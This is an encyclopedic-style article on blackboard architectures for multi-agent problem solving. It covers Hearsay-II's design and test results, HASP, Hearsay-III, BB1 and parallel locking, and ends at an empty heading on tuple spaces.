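# Blackboard architectures and the question of when agents should broadcast to a shared memory

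## What a blackboard is and why the timing of a message matters

In a blackboard system, several independent programs work on one problem by reading and writing a shared store, the blackboard. The programs communicate only through this store. Each reads what is there and adds what it can for other programs to use. The first such system was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) dates its development to between 1971 and 1976. Engineers later used the design in computer vision, process control and planning, and in the 2020s it came back as a way to let teams of language models work together.

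Researchers call the programs agents. An agent observes, decides and acts on its own. In the early systems, it could be a small specialist module inside a larger program or a whole problem-solving computer on a network. Each time an agent of either kind works something out, it has to decide whether the result is worth writing down for the others and, if so, when.

### Specialists around a board

Blackboard systems are usually introduced with an analogy. Corkill, in his 1991 article *Blackboard Systems*, asks the reader to imagine a group of human specialists seated next to a large blackboard. Someone writes the problem and the first data on the board. The specialists watch, and when one of them sees enough to make a contribution, she adds it, which may allow a colleague to contribute in turn. They continue until they have solved the problem. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric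 Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the analogy, which is older than the software, to Allen Newell, who in 1962 described workers who each read everything on a shared surface.

Suppose five agents plan a day's deliveries in a city, with one agent each for road closures, trucks, drivers' hours, customers' appointments and the weather. The road agent writes on the blackboard that the north bridge is closed until noon. The truck agent reads this and works out that the tallest truck, which does not fit through the tunnel, cannot reach the northern district in the morning. The appointments agent then moves two customers to the afternoon. The road agent did not need any information about truck heights or appointments, and nobody had to program a link between the three agents. Corkill considers it one of the design's main attractions that a blackboard can combine contributions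 whose connection the programmer could not easily have specified beforehand.

### The three parts

Corkill's definition has three components: the blackboard itself, the contributors, and a control component that decides who goes next.

The blackboard is a database open to every contributor. It holds the input data, partial solutions, rival alternatives and eventually the answer. Many entries are hypotheses, which are tentative partial solutions, usually rated for credibility. Designers tend to divide the blackboard into regions or levels so that a contributor does not have to search all of it. They also have to choose a notation. A specialised notation can express more, but its entries are useless to contributors that cannot read it.

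The contributors are called knowledge sources. Each has a condition, which specifies when it can contribute, and an action, which computes a result and writes it to the store. Knowledge sources don't depend on how each other's actions work internally, so one may apply rules while another runs a neural network or a simulation. Since none of them calls another, a programmer can add, improve or remove one without rewriting the rest.

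Control is necessary because several specialists may want the chalk at the same moment. Corkill remarks that a single piece of chalk is already a control strategy, though one that favours the fastest specialist over the most suitable. A blackboard system normally has a scheduler instead. When a knowledge source's action changes the blackboard, the system compares the change with the conditions of all the knowledge sources and adds every match to a list of waiting actions. For each waiting action, the knowledge source quickly estimates what it would contribute, how good the contribution would be and what resources it would use. The scheduler relies on these estimates to rank the list because it has none of the specialists' expertise. It then runs the top action, and the cycle repeats.

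Opinions differ on how separate the control has to be. Corkill requires a separate control mechanism, which excludes routines that merely share a global database. Nii was more permissive and let designers put control wherever they liked: in a module of its own, on the blackboard, inside the knowledge sources, or spread over several of these places. Rose (1996), in *The OPUS Pipeline*, relies on Nii's passage to justify a system for processing Hubble Space Telescope data that has no scheduler. The choice affects who decides the timing of a message. A scheduler compares all the waiting contributions and chooses the moment for each, but without one, every agent has to judge for itself when to write, usually seeing only its own part of the situation.

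### Broadcasts and private messages

A broadcast is one message made available to every agent at once, so a write to a store that all can read is a broadcast. The alternative is message passing, in which each message goes to one named recipient. (Usage varies. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of language-model teams, count broadcasts as a form of message passing too, but the narrower sense is the one that makes the contrast clear.)

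In the earlier example, each of the five delivery agents holds one fact that the other four need. Sharing all five facts takes 5 posts on a blackboard, or 5 × 4 = 20 private messages, since each agent must message the four others. For n agents the figures are n posts and n(n − 1) messages, so a team of fifty would need 50 posts or 2,450 messages. One agent could instead collect the facts from the other four and send each of them the full set, which takes only 8 messages but makes the whole team depend on that agent.

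A blackboard reduces the number of writes but not the number of reads. Each of the five agents still has to read the four facts it did not already have, which makes 20 reads in all. Fifty agents would still need 2,450 reads.

The second advantage of a blackboard is that a knowledge source can contribute without knowing which of the others will use the information, as McManus (1991) notes in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*. A private message needs an address, and the sender may not have one. Nii, in a passage that Rose quotes, observes that often "the recipient is not known, or the recipient might have been deleted." The older Hubble software had this problem. Its controller had to know where to send every message, and when a recipient stopped running, the state of the whole system became ambiguous.

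A post also remains available to read later, whereas anyone out of the room misses a loudspeaker announcement. *Web2BigTable* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents that collect information from the web, distinguishes its shared "workboard" from both message passing and one-off broadcasts because the workboard is a persistent state that every worker can read. An agent that joins late can catch up, and an entry that looked irrelevant when it was posted can become useful much later, once work on other parts of the problem has supplied the context for it.

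### What noise-free means, and what it leaves open

Much of the theory of communication among agents assumes a noise-free channel or store, in which every reader gets exactly what the writer wrote. This assumption lets researchers prove results about how much agents need to communicate, and it is often close to true of computer memory. Qi and colleagues, for example, describe an append-only store in which an agent can add a message, every other agent can read it from then on, and nobody can edit or delete it.

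Even if we assume that the blackboard delivers every message intact, a message can still contain an error, a report that was correct an hour ago but no longer is, or an abbreviation that only its author understands. Other agents may also never read it.

A reader can find a new post by polling, which means checking the store repeatedly, or by registering an interest so that the system wakes it when a matching entry appears. The people in Corkill's picture watch the board, so they are polling. Most blackboard programs use the second method, known as a trigger. Each knowledge source declares which kinds of change concern it, and the system considers activating it when such a change occurs.

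Polling a blackboard takes little computation when each check is quick. The Hubble system uses a directory of empty files as its blackboard, with all the information in the file names. A process looks through the directory for an observation whose name has the letter W, for waiting, in the right position. It then tries to change the W to a P, for processing. If a second copy of the same process has just done so, the attempt fails and the first copy moves on to another observation. This check takes almost no time compared with the processing. By contrast, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), who develop a commercial board for language-model agents at Corvic AI, point out in *The Agent Board* that an agent using a passive store must call the model every time it checks for posts, even when it finds nothing new. Their agents therefore register a watch, stop running, and start again when a relevant post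 arrives.

A trigger can miss a message that is posted just before the reader registers its interest. No new event follows to wake the reader, so it may wait indefinitely for something already on the board unless the designer adds a check for this case. Triggers can also be too coarse. Corkill reports that the Hearsay-II developers expected precise conditions written in advance to be ineffective, so they paired a simple trigger with a closer inspection of the blackboard before a knowledge source ran.

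### The costs of a post and the costs of silence

Before an agent posts a half-finished result, it must turn it into something other agents can understand and use, and it does no other work in the meantime. Sending the post then takes almost no time inside one computer, but rather longer over a slow or crowded network.

Each message also takes time to read, which the sender does not spend and can easily overlook. Qi and colleagues argue that the older literature could ignore this time because agents in older systems could scan a growing blackboard with little effort. A language model has to process every word it reads and can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Each post takes up some of that room for every agent that reads it.

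Fourth, a post can do harm. It may be wrong from the start, or it may become outdated, as when the bridge reopens at eleven but the entry still lists noon. Even a true and current post can do harm if it draws an agent away from better work of its own, which researchers call distraction. On a blackboard, any of these harms can reach the whole team at once, and agents that would have made different mistakes may all make the same one. Labels help somewhat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample design in which each entry includes its author, time of writing and level of confidence, so that a reader can discount an old or doubtful claim. When two entries conflict, the one with the higher confidence takes precedence, which works as long as the agents' confidence is justified.

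Silence has costs as well, and they are harder to see because they show up as other agents' wasted work.

- Two agents may do the same job. If the road agent does not report that it has already checked the tunnel, the weather agent may check it again for flooding.
- Agents may take actions that conflict. Two of them assign the same driver to different trucks, each with a perfectly good plan taken alone.
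- An agent may miss a constraint that only another agent has found, and build a morning's schedule on a closed bridge.

An invented example shows how to weigh the time a post takes against the time it may save. Suppose the post about the bridge takes one minute to write and one minute for each of the four other agents to read, or five minutes in total. Without the post, there is a one-in-five chance that some agent spends 40 minutes on a plan that needs the bridge. The expected loss from silence is 8 minutes, so the post is worth making. With 49 readers, the post would take 50 minutes and would not be worth making unless the larger team also had many more agents that might have planned to use the bridge.

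### Now, later, only on a surprise, or never

An agent with something to report has four options. The first is to post at once, which makes sense if other agents are about to do something that depends on the information and would be hard to undo, as when trucks are already being loaded.

An agent that waits before posting has time to confirm a doubtful report or combine several small findings into one entry that is quicker to read. But other agents may commit to a decision in the meantime. If posts stay on the blackboard, an agent doesn't have to hold information back until others need it, as long as they can find the post among the other entries when they do.

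A third option is for agents to post only when something unexpected happens. If they all have the same plan, they need to hear only about departures from it. *Co2PO* (2026), a method for agents that learn by trial and error, for example, lets an agent write to the blackboard only when its estimate of a hazard passes a threshold. Under such a rule, silence suggests that things are going as planned, but an agent may also be silent because it has crashed.

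Finally, the agent can keep the finding to itself. This is right when the other agents can already see the finding or when it would not change what they do, but the agent often cannot tell whether either is true. Corkill notes that many contributions may never prove useful, and that the value of some becomes clear only after much other work. A strict filter applied when agents write to the blackboard will therefore sometimes discard findings the team later needs.

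In the first blackboard systems, programmers wrote the rule for when to send a message by hand, mostly into the scheduler. Agents can now learn it through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually chooses more often those that earn a higher numerical reward. If sending a message is one of the actions, the agents can learn from the team's results when sending helps.

A language-model agent is a program that combines a model trained on large amounts of text with a memory and tools such as a web browser. Its designer can write the posting rule in English. Under the instructions in *Proxifield* (2026), agents that share a board should post new facts that bear on a decision, their next steps, so that teammates can divide the work, and anything they have ruled out. They must not repeat what the board already contains. To follow these instructions, an agent must read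 the board before every post and guess which facts bear on decisions that other agents have yet to make.

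## Hearsay-II, the first blackboard system, 1971 to 1980

In 1971 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a five-year programme to build systems that understand connected speech. Its planners wanted a system that would accept sentences from many speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Hearsay-II was one of Carnegie Mellon University's entries. The university's earlier system, Hearsay-I, had handled fewer than 100 words. *Organization of the Hearsay II speech understanding system* (Lesser, Fennell and colleagues, 1975) presents Hearsay-II as a continuation of Hearsay-I, since both used independent knowledge sources that communicated through a global data structure.

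Active development of Hearsay-II stopped at the end of 1976. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, published in 1980 by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes at length the finished program, its tests and the rival system that outperformed it. The program was designed to answer spoken questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?"

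### Why speech called for a shared store

Speech is uncertain for two reasons. Speakers vary their pronunciation, pause, repeat themselves and talk over background noise, so the sound that reaches the microphone differs from an ideal version of the sentence. The program then adds errors because its rules for turning sounds into syllables and words are incomplete. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", in the same sentence. These two ambiguities allow four phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Ten such two-way ambiguities would allow 2^10, or 1,024.

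Each kind of knowledge rules out only some of the possibilities. Acoustics may leave 20 candidates for a word, and grammar may rule out most of them, but only if the program is fairly sure of the previous word. Identifying that word may depend on an unclear syllable. Nobody could say in advance which decision the program should make first, because the clearest part might be the opening of one sentence and the last two words of another. On a blackboard, any knowledge source could contribute wherever the evidence was good, and the others could build on the result or correct it.

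The researchers also expected to change their minds about which knowledge sources they needed, so they wanted them to be easy to replace. They wrote about 40 in three years. Some took one or two people a couple of months, and others took up to three years.

### Levels and hypotheses

Hearsay-II's blackboard is divided into levels. The lowest level holds measurements of the sound signal, and each higher level describes the same stretch of time in larger units.

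| Level | What a hypothesis proposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | A short stretch of one type of sound | A fricative, with a likelihood for each of 98 speech sounds |
| Syllable | A syllable of a certain class | An "A-like" vowel followed by a nasal |
| Word | One word from the vocabulary | "Feigenbaum", from 0.72 to 1.50 seconds, rated 80 |
| Word sequence | Words that can stand side by side | "and Feldman", at the end of the sentence, rated 90 |
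| Phrase | A sequence that passes the full grammar | "Feigenbaum and Feldman", rated 85 |

Every hypothesis has a level, a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating. From the word level upwards, the rating is a single number between 0 and 100. The rating depends on how well the hypothesis fits the sound and on the ratings of the hypotheses that support it. A special knowledge source recalculates ratings immediately after any change.

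Two hypotheses compete if they are at the same level and overlap substantially in time. The blackboard holds both, so the program does not have to follow one to a dead end before trying the other. Competing phrases with words in common can also share them, so the program does not have to work those words out twice.

### From a change on the blackboard to the next action

In Hearsay-II, a component called the blackboard monitor checks each change to the blackboard against a list of the kinds of change each knowledge source responds to, and queues the condition program of every knowledge source that matches. If a condition program finds hypotheses that its knowledge source can use, it adds the action program to the same queue, together with two short descriptions. The stimulus frame lists the hypotheses that satisfied the condition. The response frame describes the changes the action is likely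 to make. For the knowledge source that recognises words, the stimulus frame would contain a new syllable, and the response frame would describe the word hypotheses likely to follow in a stretch of time that includes the syllable.

The queue often held more than 200 tasks. The scheduler ranked them by how much it estimated each would help recognise the whole sentence. A task scored well if it started from credible hypotheses, and long hypotheses counted for more than short ones. The scheduler also compared each task with the best existing hypotheses at the same level and time in the utterance. If one of those hypotheses went a while without becoming part of a larger one, the scheduler gave it less weight and alternatives moved up. When several hypotheses had similar ratings, the tasks that would extend them got similar priorities, so the program explored them side by side until further evidence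 favoured one.

Erman and colleagues call this opportunistic scheduling: the program puts its effort wherever the data and methods are currently best, with no fixed direction or order. The scheduler works only from the two frames and the general state of the blackboard. A few "policy" knowledge sources adjust the search from outside it, for example by setting how many words the word recogniser should post in each stretch of time and raising that number if the search stalls. (Some later systems gave control decisions a blackboard of their own.)

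This machinery did not take much of the program's running time. Erman and Lesser (1978) found that changing an entry in Hearsay-II took 12 times as long as reading one, because the monitor had to check every change against the list of interests. But the program read 29 times as often as it wrote, so monitoring took only about 4% of a run. Maintaining the queue and calculating priorities took another 5% to 7%. These shares were small because a typical action involved a fair amount of computing, and Erman and Lesser thought the design suitable only for actions that took more than about a tenth of a second.

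### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Erman and colleagues follow one sentence through the system in 39 steps. The speaker takes 2.25 seconds to ask "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" about a list of papers already on the screen.

In the first few steps, the program divides the sound into segments, groups these into possible syllables and looks up words that contain the syllables. It posts 90 words, of which four ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman") are correct. It misses "any" and "Feigenbaum".

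The ratings of single words are poor guides, so in step 6 another knowledge source looks for words that fit together. It uses a table showing which ordered pairs of vocabulary words can occur side by side in a legal sentence (1.7% of them), and checks that the end of one word meets the start of the next. It then posts four starting points, or islands: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). All four pass the full grammar, but only two are correct.

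The program now tries to extend them. After "are", the grammar allows 292 words, and comparing them with the sound eliminates 277. Of the remaining 15, the surname "Reddy" has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", has 65. A program that always committed to the highest-rated word would have gone wrong here. Hearsay-II posts both "are Reddy" and "are any", and the scheduler turns to other islands that look almost as good.

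The grammar allows 100 words before "and Feldman", and the sound rules out 76 of them. Of the rest, "Feigenbaum" has the highest rating, 80. That is lower than the rating of "Reddy", but "Feigenbaum" is a much longer word, so the scheduler continues at this end of the sentence. "Eight" is a dead end. Adding "by", "about", "cite" or "not" before "Feigenbaum and Feldman" gives four phrases with nearly identical ratings of 84, 83, 83 and 83. The differences are clearer one word further back. The only word the grammar allows before "about" is "what", which matches the sound very badly (10). The best word before "cite" is "these" (25). The best before "by" is "any" (65), which has been on the blackboard since step 11, when the program was working forwards from "are".

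In step 25, the knowledge source that joins words to phrases adds "any" to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". It finds that "any" also ends another phrase on the blackboard, "are any", and joins the two phrases directly into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. The program rules out several dozen weaker candidates, tries others such as "are Reddy cited by" for 11 more steps, finds nothing better and accepts the sentence. It then turns the sentence into an instruction to limit the list to papers by those two authors.

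The two lines of work started from opposite ends and exchanged no messages. They merged because each had left its partial results on the blackboard, where the other could use them. Such mergers happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of the merged phrases were correct. With more complex grammars, mergers were more frequent, but only about 35% of the merged phrases were correct.

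### What the tests found

The main test, at the end of 1976, used a vocabulary of 1,011 words and 23 sentences that were new to the system. The researchers first tuned the system with 20 to 30 training sentences. One person then spoke the test sentences, which averaged seven words, in a computer terminal room. Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9% of them and got at least one word wrong in 19%. The first figure is lower because an interpretation counted as correct if it produced the same database query as the sentence actually spoken. The result came close to DARPA's goals, though with one speaker instead of many. The test was also small, so a single sentence could change the error rate by more than four percentage points.

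Two other experiments tested the order of work. One compared opportunistic scheduling with no ordering. In the unordered version, the system ran every waiting condition, then every action those conditions had called for, and repeated the cycle. It got at least one word wrong in 48% of the sentences, compared with 29% for opportunistic scheduling, which also took less than half as much processing time. So the choice of which result to work on next made a large difference, even though every program could read every result on the blackboard.

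The other experiment compared a search from islands anywhere in the sentence with a search from left to right. The island method had an error rate of 33% and the left-to-right method 53%. On sentences that both recognised, the island method took 70% as much processing time. These percentages are not comparable with those from the scheduling experiment or the main test, because the vocabulary, grammar, test sentences and state of the program differed.

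The islands experiment also changed two things at once, the search order and the size of the starting group. The island method could start from groups of several words, while the left-to-right method started from single words. Erman and colleagues believe the size of the starting group was decisive. Two other teams in the DARPA programme, at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), had found that starting from islands was worse than some forms of left-to-right search, but their islands were single words. One-word islands did badly in Hearsay-II as well. A group of words that fit both the sound and each other is much more likely to be correct than one word with a good rating, so it is safer for other knowledge sources to build on.

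### Why early posting did harm

The researchers' most useful finding about timing came from a version that failed. In January 1976 they completed a configuration in which knowledge sources at every level acted as soon as they had material. One program tried to combine each new segment with its neighbours. Another took each new speech sound and reconsidered every syllable that might contain it, and the results could lead immediately to new words and phrases. This version got about nine sentences in ten wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 250 words.

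The September 1976 version, used in the example, finishes each low level before starting the next. It creates all the segments, then all the syllables, then a selection of words, and only then begins opportunistic scheduling. Erman and colleagues report that opportunistic work at the lower levels had been "ineffective and harmful" because the ratings there were not accurate enough to direct the search.

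They give figures for the word level, where ratings should already have been better than for segments or syllables. From the sound alone, the program posted only about 75% of the words actually spoken. If the omissions were independent, all the words of a seven-word sentence would be on the blackboard only about 13% of the time (0.75^7). A correct word that did appear had about 20 wrong competitors and ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth. Anything that acted at once on the top-rated word would therefore usually have started from a wrong one. It would then have posted more hypotheses based on the mistake, which would have gone into the same queue as the useful work.

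The program lost little by waiting at these levels, because the ratings could not identify the good candidates and it had to examine all of them anyway. Acting early also made the knowledge sources more complicated. Each needed extra code to check whether a new post contradicted an earlier decision and, if so, to revise that decision and whatever depended on it. Checking a single word against the sound took between ten and a hundred separate actions in the January version and one in the September version.

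Erman and Lesser concluded that acting on each result as it appears is worthwhile only if two conditions hold. The ratings must be reliable enough to point to good paths, and the alternatives must either be very numerous or take a lot of work to examine. Phrases met both conditions, but segments and syllables did not meet the first. Even with phrases, the researchers set the September program's priorities so that it would find enough good islands before extending any of them.

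The researchers replaced almost all the knowledge sources between the January and September versions, and the one that finds multiword islands was new, so the size of the improvement does not measure the effect of timing alone. Their explanation is still plausible, because it fits the separate finding that single-word islands did badly.

### What stayed off the blackboard

Hearsay-II's knowledge sources posted only some of their results. The word recogniser typically found about 50 candidates for each syllable position, posted some of them and stored the rest privately. When another knowledge source later predicted a word from the grammar, the verifying program first looked for the word on the blackboard, then searched the recogniser's private store and finally compared the word with the sound. A candidate that had seemed too weak to post could therefore still be found if the grammar predicted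 it. This made strict filtering of posts less risky, but one knowledge source needed access to another's private data.

Predictions presented a similar problem. A phrase could have several hundred possible next words, and the verifier would reject all but perhaps twenty. Creating a full hypothesis for each would have been slow, so the program attached them to the phrase as one compact list and posted only the words the verifier accepted.

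The team also learned to keep a knowledge source's internal calculations off the blackboard. An early version of the grammar program wrote every partly analysed phrase there. A later version, which used its own data structure, ran about a hundred times faster. The blackboard's uniform format made results easy to share, but it added processing time for every entry, including those no other program would read.

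Hearsay-II ran on one processor, but the researchers also simulated an early version on several, where one knowledge source could change an entry after another had read it. To prevent this, they first made each knowledge source lock the areas of the blackboard it was using. With the locks, the program had an effective parallelism of only four to six processors. Without them the figure rose to 14, and recognition was just as accurate. When an entry changed after a knowledge source had read it, the change usually triggered that knowledge source again, and it redid its work. Other knowledge sources could also correct the mistake, as they would any other. An occasional outdated entry therefore caused some repeated work, whereas the unreliable ratings of low-level posts had misdirected the search as a whole. Lesser and Erman later ran Hearsay-II as three networked systems.

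### Direct calls and HARPY

Other teams in the DARPA programme doubted that knowledge sources should communicate only through a blackboard. In BBN's system, HWIM (for "Hear What I Mean"), programs called one another directly, and the calling program selected the relevant data to pass. SRI's designers, who also used direct calls, thought that indirect communication would waste "a large potential for mutual guidance". Direct calls had a clear advantage in HWIM. Because its scheduler contained detailed knowledge of the other programs, one of its search methods could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found was also the one with the highest rating. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and needed a rule of thumb for when to stop, but its programmers could change the set of knowledge sources more easily. The two systems' error rates do not show which approach was better, because HWIM had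 a different task with a much less restrictive grammar.

A more serious challenge came from HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, which used no blackboard. Before anyone spoke, a compiler built a single network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of every word and the rules for how sounds change where words meet. This took 13 hours of computing. Every path through the network represented one legal sentence as a series of sounds.

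To recognise a sentence, HARPY went through the segments from left to right and calculated how well each path matched so far. After every segment, it dropped the paths whose scores were more than a fixed amount below the best. The search slowed down where the sound was ambiguous, because more paths scored close to the best and survived. HARPY typically matched only about 3% of the nodes.

HARPY misinterpreted about 5% of sentences, against 9% for Hearsay-II in the official results of September 1976. It used 28 million computer instructions per second of speech, while Hearsay-II used 85 million, later reduced to about 60 million by minor changes. HARPY was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's goals. Erman and colleagues call the two sets of results directly comparable, with the same tasks and test data, but their table shows that HARPY had a much larger test with both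 male and female speakers, while Hearsay-II was tested on 22 sentences from one man. The exact difference in accuracy is uncertain as a result.

The Hearsay-II researchers give three reasons for their defeat:

- HARPY's compiled network was so efficient that it could afford to search more widely. It could continue along a path that contained several badly matching segments, so it was less likely to drop the correct sentence early. Hearsay-II had to discard possibilities sooner.
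- Some of Hearsay-II's knowledge was weaker, in particular its rules for the sounds between words. The researchers regard this as an accident of development, since they could have given it HARPY's rules.
- HARPY's developers had tested and tuned it far more. They had fixed its structure earlier, and each test run cost less.

More work on the same design could have fixed only the last two. Each decision took more computation in Hearsay-II than in HARPY because the blackboard approach itself requires the program to compare the waiting actions again at every step. HARPY's programmers had combined the different kinds of knowledge in advance, so its search did not have to choose among such actions.

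Erman and colleagues accepted that HARPY's design was excellent for a small, simply structured language. They expected it to work less well on harder tasks, because programmers would have to force each new kind of knowledge into a network, and the network would grow very large as the language became more complex. They had not tested this prediction, and they acknowledged that falling prices for memory and processing would make large networks more practical. They thought a system like Hearsay-II was most useful while nobody had a good method for the problem. Once researchers found one, they could compile it and run it directly, and might no longer need the flexibility of a blackboard.

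## General-purpose blackboards and tuple spaces, 1977 to 1991

Hearsay-II's blackboard had a time axis and levels for syllables and words. To use the design elsewhere, researchers had to decide which parts belonged to blackboards in general and which only to speech. H. Penny Nii of Stanford University wrote the definition that many later writers adopted. Nii defined the blackboard model as a way of organising the information and knowledge a problem requires, and a general prescription for applying that knowledge in small steps wherever the current state of the solution allows.

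A programmer can't build a system from this definition alone, so Nii added a "blackboard framework" that describes the components and their behaviour in more detail. In *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, Nii (1986) then divides existing programs into application systems and skeletal systems. An application system, such as Hearsay-II, has knowledge of one problem built in. A skeletal system provides the blackboard and the control machinery, and its users add the knowledge.

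### Listening for ships

HASP, one of the earliest application systems outside speech, identified ships from the sounds picked up by underwater microphones. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes HASP and its successor, SIAP. Several ships could be audible in the same direction at once, and the submarines, which mattered most, were the quietest. The team spent much of the first year establishing that a program could not simply generate every possible explanation and discard the bad ones, and then adopted the Hearsay-II design.

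The levels were easy to change. The lowest level held line segments, each a steady frequency that lasted for some time. Knowledge sources joined segments into lines, lines into sets of harmonics, harmonics into sound sources such as a propeller or an engine shaft, and sound sources into vessels.

Time was harder for HASP to handle because the ocean, unlike a spoken sentence, produces sound continuously. HASP received a new summary of the signals every five minutes, so it never reached a final answer. It maintained a "current best hypothesis", with a time attached to each conclusion, and revised it as data arrived. Some evidence took hours to appear, so a knowledge source could also leave a request to run again at a stated time.

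HASP's knowledge sources could post what they expected as well as what they had found. In one example, the program rates a vessel as most likely to be of the "Cherry" class. Two of the vessel's sounds are in a known mechanical ratio, which suggests a propeller and a shaft on the same ship. If the ship is a Cherry, the propeller should have a further characteristic not yet observed, so the program adds this to a list of open problems. If the evidence turns up, the program calls the knowledge source that was waiting for it. Such a post can save other knowledge sources from searching everywhere, but it can also mislead them. Nii and colleagues warn that programs guided by expectations are prone to "finding what is being looked for". Most of HASP's inferences started from the data.

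The MITRE Corporation compared the system with two expert sonar analysts in experiments between December 1976 and March 1978. With one set of microphones, its results were comparable to an expert's. With several sets, it interpreted the scene as well as one analyst and better than the other. In the third experiment, which also tested the automatic processing of raw signals, it reported many more ships than the analysts did because its signal processor, which the sponsor had required, broke single broad lines into several narrow ones. The team largely fixed this by adding rules that used the blackboard's contents to decide which lines belonged together. The comparison involved only two analysts and a restricted ocean scene, but it showed that the design could work well outside speech.

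### A second blackboard for deciding what to do next

Hearsay-III, a skeletal system, removed the time axis and the speech levels and let programmers define their own kinds of entry. In *HEARSAY-III* (1980), Balzer, Erman and colleagues also added two ways to share unfinished work.

A program can post an unresolved choice to the blackboard. One planned application was to turn English instructions into program specifications. An instruction to acknowledge a message and pass it on might mean doing the two things in sequence or in parallel. The program posts a placeholder that lists both readings, and other knowledge sources can include the placeholder in larger structures before the choice is made.

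When the alternatives would change different parts of the solution, the program puts them in separate contexts, which are versions of the blackboard that share earlier entries but not later ones. If an entry breaks a rule, Hearsay-III marks its context as "poisoned" and suspends ordinary work there until a special knowledge source repairs the fault. A mistake in one context then does not affect the knowledge sources working in another.

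Hearsay-III's larger change was to scheduling. Hearsay-II's scheduler ranked waiting actions by a built-in method. Balzer and colleagues thought that choosing the next action was complex enough to need a blackboard too. In Hearsay-III, each waiting action is an entry on a second blackboard, used for scheduling, where special knowledge sources assign priorities and record which parts of the problem look promising. The scheduler itself can then be a short loop that runs the first action in the queue.

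By 1980 the team had tested Hearsay-III only on two small puzzles, one in arithmetic and one in code-breaking. Three larger applications were under way, and early experience with them suggested that scheduling was still difficult. Because the system ran slowly, the team also had to do far more programming than the simple design seemed to require.

Barbara Hayes-Roth took the idea further in BB1, which she described in 1985. Her earlier research on how people plan errands had found that they often depart from a top-down plan when they notice an opportunity. BB1's control blackboard holds the program's plan for its own work, from a general strategy down to a current focus. Control knowledge sources write and revise this plan while the program runs. Their pending actions are kept in the same list as actions that work on the problem.

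The delivery planners can illustrate one control cycle. Suppose the control blackboard holds a focus, "plan the northern district first", with a weight of 5. It also holds the policies "prefer quick actions", with a weight of 2, and "prefer actions that revise the plan of work", with a weight of 10. Two actions are waiting. The slow one reroutes the tallest truck in the north, and the quick one assigns drivers in the south.

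1. BB1 rates the waiting actions against the focus and the policies. Rerouting the truck scores 5 and assigning the drivers scores 2.
2. The scheduler picks the truck action and runs it. The new route completes the northern plan.
3. BB1 compares this change with the conditions of all the knowledge sources. One control knowledge source responds to the completion of a district, so BB1 adds its action, which moves the focus to the south, to the list.

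In the next cycle, the new action scores 12 because it revises the plan of work and is quick. After it runs, assigning the southern drivers scores 7, so the program has changed its priorities without modifying the scheduler.

*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Hayes-Roth, 1987) used PROTEAN, a program that works out protein structures, to show that BB1 could combine several styles of control. PROTEAN could follow a plan from the top down, respond to opportunities and work backwards from a goal. This flexibility takes computing time, because BB1 may have to choose and run a control action before it can choose the next useful piece of work. The method therefore makes sense only when a better choice saves more time than it takes to make.

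### Contributors that run at the same time

Hearsay-III runs each action to completion before starting another, but when several processors run actions at the same time, an entry can change while an action is using it. Fennell and Lesser examined this problem in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (1975 report, 1977 journal article) by simulating an early Hearsay-II on up to 32 processors. They used one spoken sentence and eight knowledge sources, mostly from the lower levels.

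| Processors | Simulated time in seconds | Speed-up, measured by processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,076 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 634 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 389 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 350 | 4.36 |
| 16 | 351 | 4.20 |

The last column exaggerates the benefit because it measures how busy the processors were, and some of their work was extra. In elapsed time, eight processors were only about 3.1 times as fast as one (1,076 ÷ 350). Part of the extra work came from reading the blackboard too early. With spare processors, a condition program could run as soon as the first relevant change appeared, often before the rest of the evidence it needed, and then had to run again. Condition programs ran 82 times on one processor and 213 times on eight. Reading too late also caused trouble: under an earlier scheduling method, one condition program ran so late that a large backlog of changes had built up, and 25 new processes then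 became ready to run at once.

Managing parallel work took about half the running time, so the program had to keep at least two processors busy to make up for the lost time.

Locking was the main obstacle to a greater speed-up. A knowledge source could lock a single entry or a whole region, meaning every entry at a given level within a given stretch of the sentence. Two knowledge sources that each held a lock the other needed would wait forever, so the system let a knowledge source request all its locks together and granted them in a fixed order. But a knowledge source often could not predict which entries it would need, so the programmers had it start by locking every region it might use and release them only when it finished.

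At most 6% of lock requests had to wait, but when processors were plentiful each wait lasted about two seconds, nearly as long as an average knowledge source took to run. In one snapshot, a single process had locked regions at three levels, and six others were waiting for it.

Without locks and with 32 processors available, the speed-up reached 11.96. That run also received the whole sentence at once instead of from left to right, so the locks may not explain all of the difference. Another set of runs, with one more knowledge source, suggests that they explain most of it. With locks and 16 processors, supplying the whole sentence at once raised the number of fully used processors only from 5.28 to 5.60. Also removing the locks and making 32 processors available raised it to 14.72.

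Fennell and Lesser also describe a method called tagging, in which a knowledge source marks the entries it is relying on and continues working while others can still change them. If a marked entry changes, the system warns the knowledge source that marked it. Before writing its own result, the knowledge source briefly locks the marked entries and checks for warnings. Tagging interferes least with other work, but it takes the most computing and is the hardest to program. Most of the knowledge sources in the simulation used locks because they were not designed to be interrupted, and adding tags afterwards proved too difficult.

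### Linda and the tuple space

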